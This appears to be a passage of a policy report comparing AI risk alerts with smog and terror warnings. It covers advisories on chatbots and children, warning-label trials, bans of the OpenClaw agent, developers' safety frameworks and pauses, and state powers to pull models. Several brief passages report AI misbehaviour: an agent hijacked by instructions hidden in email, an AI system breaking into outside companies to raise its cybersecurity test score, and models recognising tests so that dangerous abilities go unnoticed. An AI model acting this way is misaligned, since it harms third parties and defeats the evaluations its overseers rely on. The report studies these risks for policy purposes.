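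Incentives explain much of this. Officials had no measurement that could show the danger had passed, and anyone who lowered the level just before an attack would have been blamed. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later said that other officials had pushed to raise the level to orange on evidence he thought was thin. Outsiders could not judge who was right because the evidence was secret, and much of the evidence on frontier models is secret now.

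The terror alert colours did change how institutions acted. Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, found that crime in Washington fell by about 7 percent on orange days, when the city put more police on the streets. Most of the fall remained after they allowed for changes in Metro ridership, which they used to estimate the number of visitors. The police had a known task at each colour, while residents got little more than advice to be vigilant.

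In 2009 Secretary Janet Napolitano appointed a task force to review the system. That September the task force reported that the system worked better for police, state governments and companies than for the public. It found that the system communicated poorly with the public and had largely lost their confidence. Members split over whether to keep the colours, but they agreed that warnings should be narrower and more specific, and that a raised level should drop back after 15 days unless officials decided to keep it.

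The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours in April 2011. It has two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen, and each carries an expiry date. The department issued no alerts in the first four years. In December 2015 it added the bulletin, which describes general trends that do not justify an alert.

An AI scheme could copy the expiry date for its alerts about incidents. If thieves stole a model's weights, officials could issue a two-week alert and renew it only if they found signs of misuse. The same rule would achieve little for alerts about capability, because the model would be just as capable when the alert expired.

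## Who is exposed to AI risk, and could they act on advice?

Even an alert that expires on time helps only people who can act on it. Staying indoors on a smoggy day gives some protection to anyone who can do so, whether the smog comes from a steel mill or a motorway. No single precaution works that broadly against AI risks. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's medical advice can stop asking for it, but that won't stop a criminal from using the same chatbot to break into the local hospital's computers.

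Four groups face AI risk, and they differ in how much of it they control. Users talk to an AI system or give it tasks, and many of them are children. Deployers build AI into their own products and work. Operators run websites, hospitals, power grids and other systems that attackers may target with AI's help. Bystanders may not use AI, but they depend on those operators, and they can also catch an engineered disease or find a fake nude picture of themselves online. Most people belong to more than one group. For example, a clerk who asks a chatbot about her rash is a user, but she is also a bystander if an AI-assisted attack cuts off her power.

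The table shows the advice a public body might give each group at three levels of danger. Some of the everyday advice comes from real advisories, and the rest is illustrative.

| Group | Everyday advice | Advice when danger rises | Advice in an emergency | Cost of following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Check important answers; keep private details out | Stop relying on the system for health, legal or money matters | Stop using the system | Time and convenience; for some, their only private source of support |
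| Deployers | Start with low-risk tasks; limit what the system can reach | Have staff approve its actions | Switch it off | Slower work, perhaps lost customers |
| Operators | Install fixes promptly; keep backups | Install urgent fixes overnight; restrict outside access | Disconnect vulnerable systems | Staff time, then outages for everyone they serve |
| Bystanders | Watch for fraud and fakes | Little more | Follow ordinary emergency advice, such as staying at home | Small at first, possibly severe in an emergency |

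### Advice about children and chatbots

Children and teenagers who use chatbots come closest to what air agencies call a sensitive group. AACAP's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a fact sheet by American child psychiatrists for parents, warns that teenagers with anxiety or depression may be especially vulnerable. Chatbots often agree with a user's ideas, even unhealthy ones.

In June 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA) called on developers and educators to protect young people from manipulation and exploitation (Chatterjee, 2025). That November, it published a second advisory, on using chatbots and wellness apps for mental health (APA, 2025). The advisory told users not to treat these tools as a replacement for a professional, and to watch for signs of over-reliance, such as hiding their use. It asked parents to look out for poor sleep and social withdrawal, and developers to add prompts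 to take a break and to limit how much a chatbot remembers.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, or AAP (2026), followed in January with recommendations for families, doctors, companies and policymakers. In June 2026 the APA gave patients more concrete rules, including a limit on use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or friends, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). The child psychiatrists went furthest a month later, calling AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, "not safe for children" and saying parents should strongly consider removing access.

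RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. The survey took place in November 2025, after the first advisory but too early to test the others. It also can't show whether use would have grown faster without advice. No study appears to have measured whether any of these advisories changed what families did.

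The survey does show why such advice is hard to follow. Of the young people who had used chatbots this way, 63 percent had told nobody. Parents cannot limit use they don't know about, whereas a school can see smog and cancel football. Of the same users, 92 percent called the chatbots' advice somewhat or very helpful, which the researchers suggest may reflect flattery more than quality. People in California changed their routines when they could see and smell smoke, but users get no such warning from a chatbot that agrees with everything, because the agreement that harms them is also pleasant.

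Some young people would also lose more than others by stopping. APA acknowledged in its November advisory that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for those with unsafe homes or no adult they trust, and that the United States has too few therapists. Such a teenager may be unable to follow advice to see a professional instead, much as a farmworker may be unable to follow advice to stay indoors during the harvest.

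### Do warnings on the screen change behaviour?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested whether a warning makes chatbot users more careful in a randomized trial, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched diagnosis in 15.9 percent of cases with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

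This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The students already gave the AI about half the weight that people usually give an adviser in such experiments, so the warning had little room to reduce their trust further. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of switching. People who trust chatbots more might respond differently.

In the larger experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot they had instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a banner adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or a banner that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

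The plain "This chatbot is AI" banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot by up to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But participants who saw them were about as sure as the others that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends. The data rule out an increase in willingness to make amends of 0.15 standard deviations or more from the strongest label, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. The label could still have reduced participants' certainty that they were in the right by up to 0.20 standard deviations.

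People who read the label reported being slightly more willing to avoid the chatbot, but those who kept talking to it were still influenced by its flattery. Avoidance works by ending exposure, which a label doesn't do if the conversation continues. Participants answered the questionnaire straight after one chat, so nobody knows whether they actually stayed away or apologised.

The finding matters for policy because lawmakers are considering such labels, and APA's advice to developers included persistent reminders that the user is talking to a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes some public health researchers' argument that people who seek out a chatbot for company already know what it is, and that constant reminders could deepen the distress of those who are isolated. Their paper is an opinion piece, not based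 on a trial. Users can't easily turn down the flattery themselves. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that there is no universal off switch and that companies would have to adjust several settings of their own.

More specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on AI systems that state falsehoods fluently. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers because it made checking easier. Adding an explanation increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In one set of experiments covering three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. Air agencies do something similar when they name the pollutant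 and the people it threatens.

All of these experiments test labels or cues built into a system. No study appears to have examined a temporary public alert about an AI system, the real counterpart of a smog alert. If a flaw made a popular chatbot dangerous for two weeks, nobody could predict from evidence how many users would stop using it.

### Warnings about AI agents

Official warnings about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have mostly concerned organisations. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an agent released in November 2025 that can clear an inbox, book restaurants and check in for flights. It needs broad access to private data for these tasks, reads material from strangers and can send messages, so an attacker who hides instructions in an email may be able to steal files.

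Employers reacted to the AI agent OpenClaw within months. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) reports that three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had banned it by February 2026. In China, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in March against installing it on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some banned staff from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the company network. Others required only prior approval. Some told staff who had already installed it to report this so that it could be checked and possibly removed.

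China's cyber emergency team, CNCERT, also published a public guide with versions for ordinary users, cloud providers, developers and companies, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. The Hacker News (2026) lists precautions including isolating the agent in a container (a sealed-off part of the computer), keeping its control port off the internet and not storing passwords as plain text. A bank's security staff can take these precautions in an afternoon, but most people who wanted an agent to help them book a restaurant cannot.

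Some people did act. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that sellers on Chinese resale sites began offering to uninstall OpenClaw for a fee. This is good evidence that people were worried and willing to pay to avoid the risk, though there is no count of the sellers' customers. It also suggests that many users needed help even to remove the program.

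Other officials were encouraging adoption, which would undercut the notices much as free petrol from the city would undercut an air agency's action day. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to one-person companies, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs built on OpenClaw, according to Fortune (2026). KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that on 14 March, days after the notices went out, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference where engineers installed an agent free for anyone who came.

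The Chinese bans are weak evidence that advice works, because a notice from the government to a state bank is close to an order. The Korean bans are better evidence that employers will protect themselves when the danger is to their own data. An employer also has an advantage over a household because one decision covers thousands of people.

Western governments have so far relied on advice. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, they told organisations not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to begin with low-risk tasks. Nobody seems to have measured yet how many organisations followed the guidance. Following it slows deployers, because agents with limited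 access can do less.

Deployers have a legal reason to be careful. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Risks that other people impose

Operators can't avoid being targets, so advice to them is about defence. They can install fixes, keep backups and cut outside access. Operators of websites built on PHP, a common programming language, had to consider these steps when critical flaws came to light in October 2026. Operators benefit greatly from protecting themselves, so they should be more willing to act than a driver on an air quality action day. But a hospital cannot close its records system for a week, a small water company may have no security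 staff, and no advice helps when a fix doesn't exist yet.

Much of the benefit of preparing for AI failures also goes to people other than those who prepare. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that firms and agencies prepare too little because they bear the costs while the benefits spread widely. The paper proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. These plans resemble the standby plans of factories. A bystander would benefit from a good plan without having to read a warning or make a sacrifice.

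Bystanders themselves are in the worst position, and an engineered pathogen shows why. Blame is not what matters here. Most smog also comes from other people, and advice still helps against it. What matters is whether a precaution is worth its cost on the day. Roughly, it is when

p × e × H > c

Here p is the chance that the harm reaches a person that day, H is how bad it would be, e is the share of the harm that the precaution prevents, and c is the burden of taking the precaution. On a smoky day p is close to 1, since the smoke is already there. Closing the windows prevents a fair part of the harm and takes little effort. For harms from a person's own chatbot, e is close to 1 because closing the program ends the conversation.

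Suppose AI had raised the chance of an engineered outbreak to 1 percent a year, or about 1 in 36,500 on any given day. Staying at home would protect a person well, but she would have to do it every day, perhaps for years, against an outbreak that might never happen. Giving up AI would be much easier but would not protect her, since the person making the pathogen would carry on. An orange band for AI would therefore give her nothing sensible to do.

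After an outbreak began, p would rise and staying at home might make sense. But health authorities would advise that because people were falling ill, and they would give the same advice if the disease had come from an animal. The AI warning could help earlier if it led hospitals to stock protective equipment or laboratories to look harder for unusual cases. That advice would go to institutions that can prepare, and the public would hardly need to know the warning's colour.

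Qiao and colleagues propose a similar division of responsibility, based on each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want safeguards in place before release, including a way to shut the system down. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, they prioritise rapid containment.

### Being worried and being able to act

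Teenagers share many of the adults' worries. AAP reports in its advice to pediatricians that 76 percent of teenagers were somewhat or very concerned about AI collecting their personal information without their knowledge, and 72 percent about AI impersonating young people. Sixty-eight percent worried about inaccurate or biased information.

A teenager can act on some of these worries by keeping her address out of a chatbot and checking its answers against another source, but she cannot stop a classmate from turning a photograph of her into a fake. High concern in a poll is therefore a poor guide to how many people a warning could help, and an agency that alarmed her further would not give her any more control.

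People often fail to act even where they could. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users checked AI-generated content. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 percent of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. Checking takes effort every time and most answers turn out fine, so skipping it feels reasonable, but people who skip it can miss a serious error.

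### Can advisories work indirectly?

Defenders of public advisories can still argue that a bystander who can't protect herself can vote, change banks or complain. Customers, insurers, investors and voters who learn of a danger may press developers to reduce it. Air pollution offers some support for this argument. Beijing declared its first red alert after a public outcry, and Allegheny County wrote its episode rule after residents demanded action.

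The same thing seems to be happening with chatbots. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had a separate version for under-18s and was moving some users into it until they verified their age. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with the American Psychological Association, which had issued the advisories (*Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, 2026). State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from a technology policy think tank.

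It is hard to credit advisories with much of this. According to GAO, some developers added safeguards after reports linked chatbots to people harming themselves, and those reports would have alarmed parents and legislators even if psychologists had said nothing. The clearest link is OpenAI's decision to partner with the APA itself, but announcing a partnership does not make a product safer. Political pressure can also produce poor rules. Ambrose thinks many of the bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards.

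A company that made its chatbot more honest could even lose customers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which users preferred flattering chatbots to ones that pushed back. Investors showed little sign of caution over OpenClaw. Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese developer that launched its own agent built on OpenClaw, rose nearly 640 percent in the two months after listing, partly because of the same enthusiasm that officials were trying to cool. Insurers could charge more to cover a company that ignored official guidance on agents, but there is no good evidence that an AI advisory has led any of them to do so.

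Indirect pressure is also slow. Character.AI's changes came about six months after the APA's first advisory, and OpenAI's partnership about fourteen months after it. That may be fast enough for a harm that builds up over years of use. But an attack on a hospital's computers can do its damage in one night, so pressure on the developer would have to succeed before the attack.

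## Do AI companies hold back when their own thresholds are crossed?

Public pressure takes months to change what a developer does, so in an emergency much would depend on what the developer had already promised. The largest developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which name levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. These frameworks are AI's nearest equivalent to the standby plans of steel mills and power stations. Developers have held back several times since 2025, but they made some of the largest sacrifices when no threshold required them to. Over the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their promises.

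### How the frameworks work

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, four kinds of ability call for stronger protection. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds. The other two thresholds cover AI that could sabotage important work and AI that could do the work of AI researchers.

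Anthropic treats the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI starts to improve twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. The second test is demanding. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, their effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

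Anthropic's own specialists test the models and draft a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue. For known weapons, the safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), checks on users who get exemptions, and security to prevent theft of the model.

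OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still described in May as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), sets two thresholds each for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

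Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, similarly sets "critical capability levels" for dangers that include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The company's regular tests include an alert level below each critical level, so that staff get some warning before a model reaches it. When a model triggers an alert, staff prepare a response, and an internal governance body reviews the case for safety before release.

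An AI company's plan most resembles a factory's standby plan in its timing, since both set the response before the danger comes. They differ in who checks them. Under EPA's model rules, the state director can reject a weak factory plan, and Allegheny County rejected U.S. Steel's offer of a 3 percent cut at Clairton. An AI company writes its own plan, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the plan afterwards. Anthropic (2026) itself told governments in June that "self-assessment is not enough" and asked them to require outside evaluators.

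A factory also has to state roughly how much it will cut emissions and how. Anthropic's earlier policies came close to this by listing controls for each safety level. For future models it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, because it found fixed lists too rigid for a technology it could not predict. That is a fair reason, but an outsider can check whether a company has installed a listed control much more easily than they can judge whether its argument is strong.

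### What developers did

| When | Developer | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Nothing, but it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | It could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability, for which its policy has no threshold |
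| By July 2026 | OpenAI | Its own model training, for a time | A security breach |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that fell short of stricter security rules | It could not rule out its Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Its own judgement that security and alignment needed more time |

Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice build a weapon, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model could. Other developers acted similarly that year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help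 to novices.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment of 14 May excluded other sophisticated insiders too (Anthropic, 2026). The company reasoned that this weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but the timing deserves scrutiny, as it would if a factory changed its standby plan a week before an alert.

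Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer limiting access to a finished model. Anthropic offered it only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before anyone else had a model as good at finding them. This meant losing sales to everyone else. But the thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover weapons, sabotage and research, not hacking, so the company could have released the model widely without breaking that policy.

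OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the next case, Astra, a different model that was then unreleased. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After a few days of tests, staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI announced this the next day. (In 2024, Delhi's officials took about two days to impose Stage III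 after the index passed its trigger.) OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted network access and set monitors to read the model's reasoning for signs of risky behaviour. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

This is the best example so far of a framework working as a standby plan does, but it is a limited one. The pause covered only work that failed the security rules, and OpenAI did not say how much work it paused or for how long. By November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public. That release did not necessarily break the company's policy, because its framework allows release once safeguards are adequate. Unlike factories, which restart when the air clears, a developer restarts when its own staff decide that its safeguards are adequate.

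### Judging that a threshold has not been crossed

A threshold restrains a company only if its tests can show when a model has reached it, and in biology that is getting harder to show. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's novel-weapons threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

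His doubt is reasonable because evaluators must decide whether a model could replace a rare specialist throughout the making of a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19, and they cannot safely test this. They have to infer the answer from smaller tasks, whereas an air monitor measures soot directly. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice.

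Anthropic has had the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, but conceded that this was becoming harder to confirm and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. It then reworded the research threshold in April and July, and the novel-weapons threshold in May. Under the July wording, AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold if other obstacles kept overall progress from speeding up. Anthropic explained each change publicly, but like Beijing's government in 2016, it both sets the threshold and judges whether it has been reached.

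Biology may not be the only area of concern. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market debut in November. At the time, critics were accusing the company of racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

### The November delay

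On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows the intentions of its makers and users. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

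A six-week delay is half of a three-month lead, but it may have hurt Anthropic less than that suggests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, especially amid rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but it does show that investors did not immediately punish the delay.

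Part of the delay also served Anthropic directly. If its model weights were stolen, a rival would gain the company's most valuable asset, so tightening security is more like closing the windows on a smoggy day than leaving the car at home. Work on alignment and preventing misuse does more for other people. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, a substantial sacrifice for a company that competes on the skill of the same people.

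Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, so the wait it proposes for all developers is four to six times as long as the one it will accept alone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company had promised since the policy's first version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

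Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

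Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then match their protection before going ahead.

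Neither situation applies to the current race. Amodei estimates that American developers are a few months apart, which is hardly a clear lead, and strong evidence about the safety of every competitor would be hard to get. The policy contains no promise to delay in the most likely case, where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, and in November it did delay. Outsiders can credit Anthropic for that delay, but they could not have relied on it in advance.

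OpenAI adopted a clause about rivals earlier, in its April 2025 framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk, but the change is a little smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new thresholds describe a model's ability before them. Under the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's model is out without comparable safeguards and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully add to the danger. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also said in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

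Defenders of such clauses can point out that a safeguard often does little to prevent misuse if criminals can use an equally capable model without it. This argument is much weaker when the risk is a model that deceives its developer, since a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger of the first.

OpenAI's conditions also keep two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards if each must stay safer than the other. But both may lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the race, so a single reckless developer could lower the standard for all of them. The equivalent in Birmingham would have been allowing a steel mill to keep running because a nearby foundry had not shut down.

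*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues the opposite, that good practice also spreads. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic on the day its shares began trading, and several safety researchers who broke with the company argue that it has pushed the whole industry to move faster. Anthropic could be both spreading good practice and speeding up the industry, since a company that leads on safety has to stay near the front to have influence.

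### How strong are the promises on paper?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, has the most detailed scoring. It rates the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives quotations and reasons for each score.

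Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The largest gap was in governance, where combining the best practices would have scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and terms such as "severe" often had no measurable meaning. Many companies left themselves room not to pause development, the most costly step, by using phrases such as "may consider."

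Low marks were partly to be expected. SaferAI compared a young industry with others that have had decades of accidents to learn from, and its criteria adapt a scheme that some of the same researchers had designed. Stelling and colleagues also say that they scored written commitments, not conduct. A company can act more or less cautiously than its commitments suggest. Anthropic's general promise to pause was stronger in December 2025, when the scores came out, than it is now, but its longest announced delay in training came later.

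Clearer promises would still have a practical use. Allegheny County could multiply the cut U.S. Steel pledged at Clairton because the pledge included a number. A promise that a company "may consider" a step has no number to raise. AI companies may word their promises even more guardedly now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, because a vague promise is harder to break.

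### A handful of firms

Most of the evidence on air pollution suggests that appeals to AI developers for restraint will achieve little, as they did with drivers and with Birmingham's 23 companies. Like a driver, a developer that holds back bears the burden itself but shares the benefit with everyone.

But three or four developers can do something that millions of drivers cannot, which is to make their restraint depend on one another's. Suppose that two developers each gain 3 in every round if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each will hold back until it notices the other cheating, and will race from then on. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one, and k the number of rounds before cheating comes to light. Holding back pays if

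dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

If cheating is discovered after one round, a developer must value the next round at least half as much as the present one for restraint to be worthwhile. The minimum rises to 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds and to 0.84 if it takes four. The payoffs behind these figures are invented, but with other payoffs too, restraint lasts longer between patient rivals who can see what the other is doing.

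AI developers do poorly on both counts. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever kept going during a pause might take the lead (Quartz, 2026). A company that expects the race to end soon, with itself or a rival permanently ahead, has little reason to care about later rounds. Anthropic therefore wants several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to verify that the others have stopped. Evaluators working inside the companies would help people notice cheating sooner.

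*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, describes such a bargain. When a developer's model fails tests for dangerous abilities, the developer pauses the related work and other developers are told. They pause similar work too, and everyone resumes only when the necessary precautions are in place. The mildest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure, and the strictest is a legal duty. Even the voluntary version may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

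In June 2026 OpenAI insisted that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of development. A day later Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the end of November OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits that developers would agree among themselves, measured partly by perplexity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have a policy on the pace of development ready by that date.

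## Who could be ordered to curtail an AI system?

Developers may find it easier to hold back if a government can make their rivals do the same. As of December 2026, the European Commission and Chinese regulators both have the legal power to remove an AI model or service from their markets. The United States has no law written for that purpose, but in June its government forced two leading models offline with a letter about export licences. A bill in Congress would create a set procedure, and California's governor wants a similar power for his state.

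| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What officials can do, or could |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Suspend a service, or block a foreign one |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Collect incident reports and seek fines, but not stop a model |
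| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | Examine a model before release if its developer agrees |
| US export controls | In force; used against two models in June 2026 | Require a licence for foreign access |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House committee | Order anything up to a shutdown after an incident |
| California's November recommendations | No bill yet | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |

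### Powers already in force

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can demand documents from a provider (the Act's word for a developer) and test the model itself. Under Article 93 it can then request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, 3 percent is $1.5 billion.

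The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk before harm occurs if the Commission's own tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, much as air officials act on a forecast. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to answer before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten that if the matter is urgent. Birmingham's companies complained in 1971 that they had no such notice. Testing is likely to be the slowest step, because the Commission has to gather evidence about each model, while an air agency already has a monitor running.

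Chinese regulators have a blunter power under the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one, and they can have network operators block a foreign service. Many of the violations the measures define concern forbidden content, so the power serves censorship as well as safety.

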